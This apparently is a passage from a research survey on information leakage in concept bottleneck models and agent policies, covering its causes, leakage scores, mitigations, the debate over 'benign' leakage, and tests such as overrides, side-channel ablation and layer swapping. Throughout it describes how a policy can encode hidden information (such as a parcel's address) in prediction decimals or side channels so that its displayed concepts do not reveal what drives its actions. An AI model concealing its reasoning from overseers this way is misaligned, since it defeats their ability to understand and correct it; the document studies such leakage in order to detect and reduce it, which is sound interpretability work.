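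Missing concepts are a third cause. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. A model given only the signs of the first two would be right at most 75% of the time, because the answer depends on the third sign whenever the first two differ. A jointly trained bottleneck with those two concepts was right more than 90% of the time for small enough λ, so it must have used information about the third sign. Each of its two concept values predicted the third sign with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the model had all three concepts, the scores for predicting one concept from another's value were lower, at 0.63 to 0.67, but still above guessing.

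They also tried adding an unlabelled value to the bottleneck, hoping it would take up the missing concept and keep it out of the labelled values. It did not reliably do so, and the labelled values still predicted the third sign with scores of 0.68 and 0.69. This suggests that giving a policy a side channel for unnamed information doesn't keep that information out of its named predictions.

The fourth cause is a final layer that is too simple to compute the answer from true concept values. The headlight robot has this problem because no weighted sum of two switch positions can be high for "neither" and "both" and low for the other two cases. Joint training can solve the task only by distorting the predictions until a weighted sum of them gives the right answer.

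A simple final layer can also make corrections less useful without leakage. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer final part of their x-ray models with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, even in the independent models, where the final part learns only from true values. They could not explain why. Before attributing a poor response to corrections to leakage, an engineer should therefore compare the model with a leak-free one that has the same kind of final layer.

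### Concepts represented by vectors

Concept embedding models replace the single number for each concept with a vector, a list of numbers. This vector mixes a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, weighted by the predicted probability p that the concept is present. The concept slots of the StarCraft agents that Sun and colleagues studied work the same way.

Vectors have the most room for leakage because the concept error trains p to be accurate but doesn't limit what else the two vectors contain. A parcel robot of this kind could write the address into both vectors instead of hiding it in the decimals of p. Correcting p from 0.90 to 1 would then leave the address intact, and the robot would still deliver every parcel. This good result would be misleading, because the engineer would have corrected only the part of the message that the screen shows.

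Designers include this capacity on purpose, so that a model can stay accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) defends some leakage on principle in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, while Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the richer vectors may make concept embedding models less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks. Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in concept embedding models whatever training settings they chose. In the final version of their paper, they describe concepts-task leakage as present by design and also report leakage between concepts.

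*Measuring What Matters* includes a direct comparison, based on one training run for each design:

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The concept embedding model and the probabilistic bottleneck, which both use vectors, scored about two or more times as high as the ordinary bottleneck. But Parisini and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores for vectors with scores for single numbers, so the argument from the design is better evidence than these figures.

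The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. The answer doesn't depend on the concept values, so they don't need to contain anything extra. A leakage score cannot detect that the model bypasses its concepts in this way.

### What may differ for an agent

All of these experiments used classifiers, which give one answer per input and learn from correct answers, whereas an agent acts many times and learns from rewards. The points below are reasoning about what those differences change, not experimental results.

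The pressure to leak may be harder to control. In a jointly trained policy, such as those in the game of tag, doubling every reward has about the same effect as halving λ, unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Designers can't always compensate by raising λ, since Grupen's agents earned almost nothing at λ = 5 and above. But rewards are a noisier signal than correct answers, so an agent might take longer to develop a useful code. LICORICE removes the pressure by freezing its predictor before the policy learns from it, which amounts to sequential training within each round. Its policies could still learn to use accidental leakage like that in the digit test.

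Missing concepts are also likely to be common, because concept lists usually describe the present scene, and a good action often depends on how things are moving or on what the agent was about to do. The *Prism* agent that played Breakout from cluster numbers failed because the clusters did not capture the ball's speed and direction. If it had received predicted probabilities and trained jointly, it might have played well by encoding the ball's motion in the decimals of those probabilities.

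Repetition can make a small leak important. Suppose the decimals at each step point to the parcel's correct branch only 60% of the time. One reading carries 0.03 bits, which is easy to dismiss as estimation error. But the address stays the same for the whole trip, so a robot with a memory could take the majority of 101 independent readings and be right about 98% of the time. Small effects add up even without a memory. If correcting the predictions changes 1% of turns, independently of one another, 63% of routes with 100 forks will include at least one changed turn.

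The scores need adapting because an agent has no correct answer at each step to use as y. Using the action it took instead makes ordinary mistakes look like leakage. For example, suppose a robot always turns right when its screen shows "obstacle" and left when it shows "clear", where both are equally common and the head is wrong 10% of the time in each case. The predicted value determines the turn and so provides 1 bit about it, while the true value provides only 0.53 bits. CTL would be 0.47, even though the head outputs only two values and its output contains no hidden information. I(A;P|word), which measures the information the exact value adds about the action beyond the word on the screen, is correctly zero here.

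Corrections are also harder to interpret in a robot than in a classifier. Correcting a classifier's concepts for one x-ray doesn't change which x-ray comes next, but correcting a robot's predictions can send it down a different corridor. It may do badly there because the correction removed information hidden in the predictions or because it never trained in such places. An average reward after corrections, as in Grupen's replacement test, combines both effects. To separate them, an engineer could replay recorded situations, correct the predictions in each one and count how often the robot's chosen action changes, without executing the action.

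## Ways to reduce leakage, and whether all leakage is harmful

Engineers can reduce leakage by limiting the information the predictions can carry, or by changing the training so that it no longer rewards hidden information. Both usually reduce accuracy if the concept list omits something the task needs. Most of the experiments again use classifiers rather than agents.

### Rounding predictions to yes or no

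In a hard bottleneck, the final part of the model receives only a yes or a no for each concept. The parcel robot's policy would receive "yes" for both 0.90 and 0.98, so it could no longer tell where the parcel should go. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If the classifier gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs, its final part can name the animal by comparing the two numbers, but not once both are rounded to "yes".

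According to Havasi and colleagues, hard models are less accurate for two reasons. First, the concepts may leave out information the task needs. To address this, the researchers add a side channel that also carries only yes-or-no values. Second, the model predicts each concept separately, so it can predict both "fur" and "scales" for one animal. The researchers therefore have the model predict the concepts one after another, using the earlier ones as inputs.

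Rounding limits how much information the predictions can carry but doesn't guarantee what they mean. With k yes-or-no values there are 2ᵏ possible messages, or 1,024 for ten values. If the task error can change the concept predictor, training can use some of those messages to pass other information to the policy. Suppose the parcel robot also has a "wet floor" head, and the floor is wet at one fork in 50. Joint training could make this head output "yes" whenever the parcel goes right, and the policy would then get the address from a value labelled "wet floor". Rounding gives no useful gradient, so this kind of training needs a workaround, such as the one Havasi and colleagues use to train their side channel.

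Rounding does make such a code easier to catch, because the "wet floor" output would be wrong half the time. A rounded prediction that is always right carries nothing beyond the true concept. If it is wrong in a fraction e of cases, the most it can add is

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

A concept that is 96% accurate can leak at most 0.24 bits. Fifty such concepts could leak up to 12 bits, and identifying one of 200 bird species takes only 7.6. Real models may leak less, but high concept accuracy alone can't rule out a hidden code in the concept predictions.

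Yes-or-no concepts can be accurate but irrelevant. The random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues helped to tell odd digits from even ones, even when given as true yes-or-no values. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) counts this as leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as information that is in the exact values but not in the hard values, so rounding removes all of it. Under either definition, a person who reads a hundred irrelevant answers learns little about why the model chose "odd".

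### Training the two parts separately

With independent training, the final part can't learn what the decimals mean unless an engineer later retrains it on the predictor's outputs. Makonnen and colleagues explain that this training lowers performance because the two parts can't exchange information while they learn. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) found that an independently trained model classified news articles correctly 86.6% of the time, against 90.6% for an ordinary network. On 15 bird species, the figures were 66.2% and 91.3%. Of all the concept models compared, the independent ones had the smallest concept errors but the lowest classification accuracy.

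### Penalising extra information

Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the usual loss, which penalises a concept's value z for differing from a fixed target:

L = L_task + β · L_concept + γ · (z − t)², where t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent

During training, the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value, which makes small differences useless. Suppose the parcel robot outputs 3.2 for an obstacle when its parcel goes right and 2.8 when its parcel goes left. Both are 0.2 from the target, and with that much noise the policy could hardly tell them apart.

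The penalty comes from a bound on I(Z;X|C), the information that the value z carries about the input beyond what the true concept provides. This can't exceed the average divergence between two distributions of z, one that depends on the input and one that depends only on the concept. When both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. For the robot, that is 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits.

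To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some facts about each image off the concept list. They then gave a classifier the model's internal values and the true concepts, and measured how much of the uncertainty about the omitted facts it could remove. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one that has the strongest penalty. It also gives the accuracy of a hard model that predicts concepts one after another.

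| Images | Hidden facts recovered, ordinary | Hidden facts recovered, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (generated objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D (generated objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, ten classes) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
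| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |

On the generated objects, the concepts contain little information about the answer, and accuracy on the answer collapsed without leakage. The ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect scores must therefore have come mostly from information outside the concepts. For this reason, Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop is not a defect. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. But on CIFAR-10 the penalty removed very little leakage, and they acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult when images vary a lot.

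The hard model's internal values leaked as much information about the hidden facts as the ordinary model's did, 28.2% on MPI3D. Rounding removed this information only from the final part's input. This matters if engineers later connect another component to the internal values.

With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, the classifier recovered only 2.5% of the hidden facts, but the model still predicted the object's shape correctly every time. The concepts alone allow about 30% accuracy. The measurement covered the colours of the floor and walls, and a model can leak the shape without leaking either colour. So a model can do well on a test for particular hidden facts and still leak the answer itself.

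*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a related penalty reduced leakage and raised accuracy on three image collections, including CUB and AwA2. The penalty applies to all information about the input, while training preserves information about the answer. This objective doesn't separate information that belongs to a concept from other information that helps with the answer, so the higher accuracy could come partly from leakage, although discarding irrelevant detail may well improve a classifier too.

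### Training against a leakage score

The f-CBM model of Moreau and colleagues adds a version of the concepts-task leakage score to the loss:

L_leak = [(I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)]²

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c its true value and y the correct answer. Estimating mutual information often involves sorting values into bins, which gives no gradient to train on, so the method instead places a smooth bell curve around each sample. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training so it doesn't disturb early concept learning. Another cause of leakage is an overly simple final layer, so f-CBM learns a separate response curve for each concept and answer, and adds the curves up.

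Moreau and colleagues tested the penalty on illustrated articles from four news sections, using 195 concepts. It reduced the leakage score from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Early in training, values for "athletic performance" differed between technology, music and food articles for no good reason, but these differences later almost disappeared. f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as the researchers replaced more of the predicted concept values with true ones. On the 15 bird species, its accuracy of 79.3% was well above the independent model's but 12 points below the ordinary network's.

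The news result depends on how good the "true" concept values are. A language model proposed the concepts, and other models scored each article and picture by its similarity to each concept. If those scores already contain information about the news section that the concept's name doesn't suggest, the penalty does not count it as leakage.

The penalty is also computed for one concept at a time. Suppose the parcel robot has two heads, and each shifts its output slightly up or down. The first shift follows the colour of the wall, which has nothing to do with the address. The second matches the first if the parcel goes right and is the opposite if it goes left. Neither output alone reveals the address or the other output, so both leakage scores are zero, but together they give the address exactly. A policy with ordinary neural network layers could recover the address from the two outputs, but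 the final part of f-CBM couldn't, because it only adds up separate contributions.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Havasi and colleagues put the usual objection to leakage plainly: a supervisor can't be sure whether a model predicts a concept because it is likely to be present or because the value encodes something else. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. The argument has five steps:

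1. Concept lists are normally incomplete. Labels are expensive, nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, and models with automatically generated lists still tend to trail ordinary networks.
2. A model that uses only pure concept values can't make up for what the list lacks, so it will be less accurate.
3. People do not accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability, as user studies suggest.
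4. A practical model therefore needs task information that the concepts don't contain. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as leakage whether it travels inside the concept values or through a side channel.
5. Such leakage need not spoil corrections, provided that correcting a concept leaves the additional information intact and the model still responds to the corrected value.

Leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions. Let X be the input, Y the answer, C the concepts, and R the part of the model's internal values that a correction leaves unchanged. The first condition, sufficiency, is I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C), which means that R contains nearly all the information the input gives about the answer beyond what the concepts give. The second, localisation, is that the information a concept adds about the answer is in the part that a correction overwrites.

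The proposed training objective, L_int, is the task error after replacing every predicted concept with its true value and leaving R unchanged. Minimising it provably produces sufficiency if localisation holds. With a flexible enough final part, the smallest achievable error is the uncertainty about Y that remains once C and R are known, which is H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). Training can't change H(Y|C), so reducing this error means increasing I(Y;R|C). Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to produce localisation too, because reading a concept from the place where corrections put it is simpler than encoding it a second time elsewhere.

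The main experiment used CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. It compared a model that had a side channel of 500 unlabelled values and trained with L_int to one that trained independently without a side channel. The first named the species correctly 73.31% of the time and the second 47.61%. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with scores of 93.65 and 93.90 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model with the side channel also responded well to corrections, while a model of the same design trained without L_int hardly responded.

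Espinosa Zarlenga then compared which inputs carried the five largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, nearly as many as two independent models trained from different random starts, which shared 4.45. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. This is good evidence that the two models use the concepts in similar ways. It doesn't show that the concepts determine the answer, because 500 unlabelled values with small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the accuracy gap of almost 26 points suggests that they often do.

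The paper concedes that a person can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but adds that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This conflates explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct answer. An incomplete list can fully explain the model's answer even though it can't fully explain the correct one. If a model with a hard bottleneck has only the concepts "fur" and "tail" and outputs "cat", those two values and the final part of the model fully determine that output, even when the animal is a dog.

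### When a correct fix makes things worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, qualifies the argument. The paper proves that leakage can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as desired, and that correcting a concept can still increase the error by any amount.

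Their construction works for a robot that should slow down by 1 unit for an obstacle and by 10 for a person. Obstacles and people are each present half the time, independently, and the obstacle head is wrong 1% of the time. The side channel carries "same" if the presence of a person matches the head's obstacle prediction (both yes or both no), and "different" otherwise. Suppose there is an obstacle and no person, but the head outputs "clear". The side channel carries "same", so the policy correctly infers that nobody is there, and the robot's speed is off by 1. If an engineer then corrects "clear" to "obstacle", the side channel still carries "same", which now implies a person, and the robot slows by 11 units instead of 1. Over all situations, correcting the head raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

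This example counts against the two conditions more than against L_int, which would penalise this error. Espinosa Zarlenga had also cautioned that benign leakage alone doesn't make a model respond well to corrections, because its response also depends on its final part. The more practical problem is that L_int only covers the case where someone corrects every concept, while a real overseer might correct two or three.

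Verghese and colleagues tested this on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. For each list they trained models with side channels and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting everything slightly reduced the average task error, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the error was higher than with no corrections. They then added a second objective, L_mono, which samples a partly corrected set of concepts, corrects one more and penalises any increase in the error:

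L_mono = average of max(0, error after the additional correction − error before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Accuracy barely changed, at 77.94% with neither objective, 78.21% with L_int and 78.11% with both. The concept predictions, however, were slightly worse than with neither objective.

These percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because an order counts as harmful however small the increase. With L_int alone, the worst increase along the way averaged 0.0054, compared with 0.0198 for correcting everything in a model with neither objective. Adding L_mono reduced the worst increase to 0.0004. But these are averages over many images, and a correction that helps on average can still do harm in the case an overseer is looking at. Harm was also greater when the concept list left out more of what the task required, which is the situation the defence of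 leakage is about.

### Good corrections and knowing what the policy relied on

Much of this dispute comes from judging leakage by two different aims. If the aim is to fix mistakes, leakage is acceptable as long as corrections reliably improve the result. Engineers can measure whether they do, and L_int and L_mono together come fairly close to ensuring it in these experiments.

If the aim is to know what the policy relied on, training for sufficiency works against it. Sufficiency requires the unlabelled part of the model to hold all the relevant information that the concepts lack. The model becomes more accurate only by using that information, and its output then depends on something the concepts don't show. So when the concept list is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain a policy that meets this standard.

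The delivery robot whose side channel detects people shows how much the two aims can differ. It turns right if the screen shows "obstacle" or if somebody is in the left branch, and both are good reasons. Correcting a wrong "clear" to "obstacle" always sends it right, and correcting a wrong "obstacle" to "clear" sends it left unless somebody is there. Both responses are correct. No correction makes this robot worse, so it would pass every test in the dispute over benign leakage. But its screen accounts for well under half of the information that decides its turns.

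The hidden part may also contain a less sensible cue than people, such as yellow tape. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit such accidental cues, but regards this as a general weakness of neural networks, not a specific objection to leakage. That is a fair account of the cause, but where the cue enters still matters to an overseer, because a policy that picks up tape through an unlabelled channel can follow it without anything on the screen showing it.

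Havasi and colleagues offer a way to limit this problem while keeping the side channel. Their model can also answer without the side channel, by replacing its unlabelled values with ones that typically accompany the stated concepts. They recommend this version when a person must know every concept that contributed, and the full version when accuracy matters more and a partial explanation is enough. An overseer could also run both versions on the same situation. If the delivery robot turns right at a clear fork with its side channel and would probably have gone left without it, the concepts on the screen don't include the reason for the turn, and someone should look at the camera image.

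## Tests of whether the predictions account for the action

There are at least six ways to test whether a policy acts on the predictions it displays. A policy can pass one test and fail another, so it matters which test a developer reports.

A new version of the delivery robot helps compare them. Its prediction head outputs 1 if the left branch has an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and it is always correct. A side channel outputs 1 if the floor has yellow tape and 0 otherwise. The robot turns right if either value is 1. In the familiar corridors, half the forks have an obstacle, and the staff have put tape at exactly those forks.

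### Recovering the action from the predictions

One test is to hide everything except the predictions and try to work out the action from them. An engineer records the predictions and the action in many situations, trains a separate decoder to guess the action from the predictions, and checks its accuracy on new situations. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a completeness score for classifiers:

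η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_full − A_chance)

A_concepts is the best accuracy any decoder can reach from the concepts alone, A_full is the accuracy of the original network, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the correct labels. For an agent, the engineer would measure it against the action the agent chose, so A_full is 1 if the policy always acts the same way in the same situation.

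A score of 1 means that the predictions contain enough information to reproduce the action in the situations tested. A low score means that some information is missing, but the policy may still use every prediction on the list. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a network detects whether an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept is present half of the time, independently of the others. The score is 1 when the list includes every concept but 0 when it leaves one out, because the omitted concept can always reverse the answer.

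For a single yes-or-no concept and two possible actions, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for the decoder's best accuracy. Count a right turn as +1 and a left turn as −1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average turn when the screen shows "obstacle" and "clear". Then

A_concepts = ½ + ½ (|m₁| · share of "obstacle" + |m₀| · share of "clear")

In the familiar corridors, the delivery robot always turns right at "obstacle" and left at "clear", so A_concepts is ½ + ½(½ + ½) = 1. This gives a perfect completeness score of (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. The test can't detect that the robot also follows tape, because this side channel duplicates the prediction at every familiar fork. Debot and Marra make the same objection to a related score by Havasi and colleagues, which can be high even when a model relies heavily on its side channel.

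Suppose the robot moves to a building with tape at every blocked fork and also at a fifth of the clear ones. The average turn at "clear" becomes −0.6, A_concepts falls to 0.9 and the completeness score falls to 0.8. The score fell even though the robot hasn't changed, so a completeness score describes a policy only in the situations where someone measured it.

A high score also doesn't show that the predictions mean anything. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models made by adding a concept layer to a trained network, then training a new final layer on the concepts. When they replaced the concepts with random combinations of the network's features, accuracy approached that of the original network as the number of combinations grew. Lists of named concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random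 combinations.

They also prove that nothing is lost in a simplified case, where the network's features vary in only m independent directions and its original final layer is linear before it converts scores to probabilities. With m or more random combinations, there are at least as many equations as unknowns, so a new final layer can solve for the original features and reproduce the network's answers exactly. A long list of meaningless outputs can therefore score 1 for completeness. An engineer can check for this by comparing the score with that of an equally long random list.

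The test can detect leakage if it is run twice, once with the exact values and once with only the words on the screen. The parcel robot encoded its parcel's destination in the decimals of an obstacle prediction, so it scores 1 with the exact values and 0 with only the words.

### Doing better than the true values allow

A model that bases its answers only on what its concepts mean can't beat the best possible predictor that receives their true values. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore measure leakage as surplus accuracy:

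Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

One test used small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags. With eight concepts such as "tops", a model using only the true concept values could reach at most 60% accuracy, because a top might be a T-shirt, a pullover or a shirt. An ordinary bottleneck scored 91.19%, a surplus of about 31 points, so it must have used information that the concept names don't convey. Another version let each answer use only the concepts that a designer had linked to it. Without a side channel, this version scored 57.10%, so it had no surplus.

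In a strict bottleneck, any surplus is strong evidence of leakage, but the lack of one doesn't rule leakage out. When Kalampalikis and colleagues added three concepts about seasons, the true concept values allowed 100% accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck scored 92.00%, hardly more than before, and its surplus was now zero. The test can't show whether it used the new concepts properly or kept relying on hidden information. Errors in the concept predictions can also lower accuracy enough to hide a surplus.

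*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* describes a test that avoids the ceiling. The test trains one simple classifier on the first few predicted concepts and another on their true values, compares their scores, and repeats this for longer and longer lists of concepts. The true values of a short list rarely determine the answer, so the classifier trained on predictions has room to score higher.

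The comparison predictor also has to be able to combine the concepts correctly. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a linear classifier on the true concepts. If a lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is up, a linear classifier is right at most 75% of the time. A leak-free model that combined the switches correctly would always be right, and the 25-point difference would look like leakage.

Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a side channel, which can legitimately outperform the true concepts. This exception is reasonable if the aim is to detect leakage. But for someone reading the display, a surplus over the true concepts still shows that the model uses something the display leaves out.

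For an agent, the test compares its reward, rather than its accuracy, with that of a policy that receives only the true concepts, like the one Ye and colleagues trained. If the agent earns more reward, it probably has information beyond those concepts, but the other policy might instead have learned less well from its own experience.

### Overwriting a prediction

An override test measures how often an agent's action changes when researchers overwrite its prediction in recorded situations. *Prism* and Grupen used versions of this test on game agents, and researchers do the same with written reasoning by editing the text.

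The table shows what happens when an engineer reverses values inside the delivery robot at familiar forks.

| Fork | Usual turn | Prediction reversed | Side channel reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no tape | Left | Right | Right | Right |
| Blocked, with tape | Right | Right | Right | Left |

Changing "clear" to "obstacle" makes the robot turn right every time, while changing "obstacle" to "clear" never changes its action. An engineer who tried only one of these edits would conclude either that the prediction controls the turn or that the robot ignores it, depending on which one they tried. Over all forks, the edits change the action half of the time, which shows that the robot uses its prediction but not why the other half had no effect.

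Overriding a prediction changes its form as well as its meaning, and the new form can affect the result. *Measuring What Matters* controls for this in models that classify drawings of fictional robots by their body parts. The researchers first replaced the concept predictions with the model's own answers rounded to yes or no, which left every stated concept the same. They then replaced the same predictions with the true answers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the drawings where they intervened.

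| Model and concepts | Own rounded answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, concepts that determine the label | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding model, same concepts | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Energy-based model, same concepts | −11.2 | −1.6 |
| Bottleneck with automatically labelled concepts | −11.3 | −14.7 |

For the last model, correcting the concepts seems to do harm, but most of that harm also occurs when the replacement values leave the stated concepts unchanged. The researchers conclude that the models trained on automatically labelled concepts relied on leaked information, which any replacement removes. An agent's engineer can run the same control by writing the standard value for "obstacle" over a prediction that already means "obstacle". If the agent's turn changes, either the policy was using other information in the prediction, or the standard value is unlike the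 values it usually receives.

An override can also remove information while adding little. In the probabilistic bottleneck in *Measuring What Matters*, correcting a concept replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For concepts that the detector couldn't recognise, the two learned vectors were nearly identical, so the correction removed what the image had provided and added little about whether the concept was present.

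### A model that passes by not using its concepts

The energy-based model in the table had almost no leakage by the scores of Parisini and colleagues, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts until someone intervenes. An overseer choosing the design with the least leakage would pick this model.

Overriding a concept doesn't straightforwardly show how the model normally works, because the model switches to predicting from its concepts as soon as someone corrects one. Its answer may then change as expected, even though it normally follows a different procedure. Replacing the model's concepts with its own rounded answers does reveal the switch, as the fall of 11.2 points suggests.

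The concepts did influence the model through training, though not helpfully. With a concept list that lacked some of the foot shapes in the test, retraining the model without the concept errors raised its accuracy by about 8 points on average over four runs. Learning the incomplete concepts had evidently made the shared image features less useful, so the concepts affected the model's accuracy without contributing to any particular answer.

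### Holding the predictions fixed

To look for a bypass, the engineer keeps the predictions the same and changes something else, either in the world or inside the agent.

To test the delivery robot, someone can lay tape at a clear fork. The screen still shows "clear", but the robot turns right, which reveals the side channel even though the completeness score was perfect. Reversing the side-channel value inside the agent gives the same result, as the table of turns shows, without a visit to the corridor.

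At a blocked fork, removing the tape or overwriting the prediction has no effect on its own, because the one left unchanged still sends the robot right. Taken separately, the two tests suggest that neither matters, but the robot turns left only when the engineer reverses both. An engineer who finds no effect from single edits should therefore also try them together.

Debot and Marra turn this into a score for models with side channels. They run each model normally, then again with its side-channel values replaced by a fixed average. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer. In a similar test, the engineer could give the delivery robot the side-channel value from a randomly chosen familiar fork. This would change its turn at half of the clear forks and none of the blocked ones, so its turns in the two runs would match 75% of the time.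 A robot that didn't use the side channel would score 100%.

Debot and Marra found low scores for existing designs trained only for accuracy. Scores were low even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, so the final part of some models could have computed the sum without the side channel. So a policy may also use a side channel it doesn't need. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two runs. For one linear model that judged whether a face looked young, the most accurate versions with and without the penalty were both about 85% accurate, but the version with the penalty had much more of its total weight on the concepts.

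They prefer their score to tests based on overrides because a model can respond strongly to corrected concepts and still take a lot of information from elsewhere, as the delivery robot does at clear forks. But the score needs a fairly large sample. They give a margin of 2 points either way for a score of 60% measured on 1,000 inputs, but the inequality they use gives 4.3 points. A margin of 2 points would require about 4,600 inputs.

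Kalampalikis and colleagues instead compare how much the concepts and the side channel each contribute to predictive performance. They divide the concepts' contribution by the total. When this ratio is near 0, the model's output doesn't depend on its concepts, and overriding them has no effect. Randomly switching off the side channel during training raised the ratio, and correcting the concepts then improved accuracy more. The researchers treat a ratio above 0.5 as enough, but up to half of the model's performance could still come from information nobody can read.

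These tests don't count information that a model holds but doesn't use. In *Measuring What Matters*, a concept embedding model was tested on some foot shapes it hadn't been trained on. A probe on the model's vectors could still tell with 99% accuracy whether these feet were pointed or flat, but the model made little use of this information.

A strict bottleneck has no side channel to vary, so the engineer should test for leakage by holding only the displayed words fixed and varying the numbers behind them within their usual range.

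### Swapping the final layers

If predictions mean only what their names suggest, a final layer trained on one model's predictions should also work with another model's predictions of the same concepts. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tests this by training several models separately and connecting the concept predictor of one to the final layer of another. The swap drop is the accuracy of the model that supplied the final layer minus the accuracy of the combination. A large drop suggests that the predictions have taken on a meaning specific to a predictor and its own final layer.

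Five models trained on the CUB bird images with 112 concepts averaged 70.7% accuracy with their own final layers and 70.2% with swapped ones, a drop of 0.49 points. Other models were trained to name simple coloured shapes, with five possible answers and different weights on the concept error.

| Weight of concept error | Accuracy with own final layer | Accuracy after swapping | Concept predictions correct |
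|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With the smallest weight, the models named nearly every shape, but after swapping they did no better than chance. Their concept predictions were close to chance, so an ordinary accuracy check would have caught these models too. The experiment doesn't show how well swapping detects a code hidden in accurate predictions, which is where swapping would be most useful.

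Swapping the final layers of two agents could in principle detect a code hidden in the exact values of their predictions. Suppose two parcel robots both report obstacles perfectly, but one outputs 0.90 for parcels that go left and 0.98 for those that go right, while the other does the opposite. If their final layers were swapped, every parcel would go the wrong way at blocked forks. But if both robots had happened to learn the same code, every parcel would still arrive and the robots would pass the test.

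Separately trained models could share codes because they often start from the same pretrained network. The LessWrong post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* links the hidden information common to its bird models to their shared pretrained network. The models of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also started from one pretrained network. Some of them still failed the swap, so a shared start doesn't always hide leakage, but the shared start makes the small drop on CUB less reassuring. Accidental leakage could also be similar in every run, for example when a prediction partly follows the overall shape of a handwritten digit.

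A final layer might also succeed by counting how many concepts are present, regardless of which ones. To check this, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave the final layers true concept values in scrambled positions, so that the input for beak shape might receive the value for wing colour. Accuracy on CUB fell from at least 98% to 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species. Shuffling each concept's values between images had the same effect. The final layers therefore depended on which concepts were present together.

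When the correct rule from concepts to answers is known, an engineer can replace the trained final layer with that rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this for images of single objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. One model, which had learned its concepts from very different pictures such as abstract patterns, classified every object correctly with its trained final layer but only 21% with the correct rule. Another, which had learned from labels produced by an object detector, fell from 100% to 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. In both cases the trained final layer had compensated for concept values that did not mean what their names suggested.

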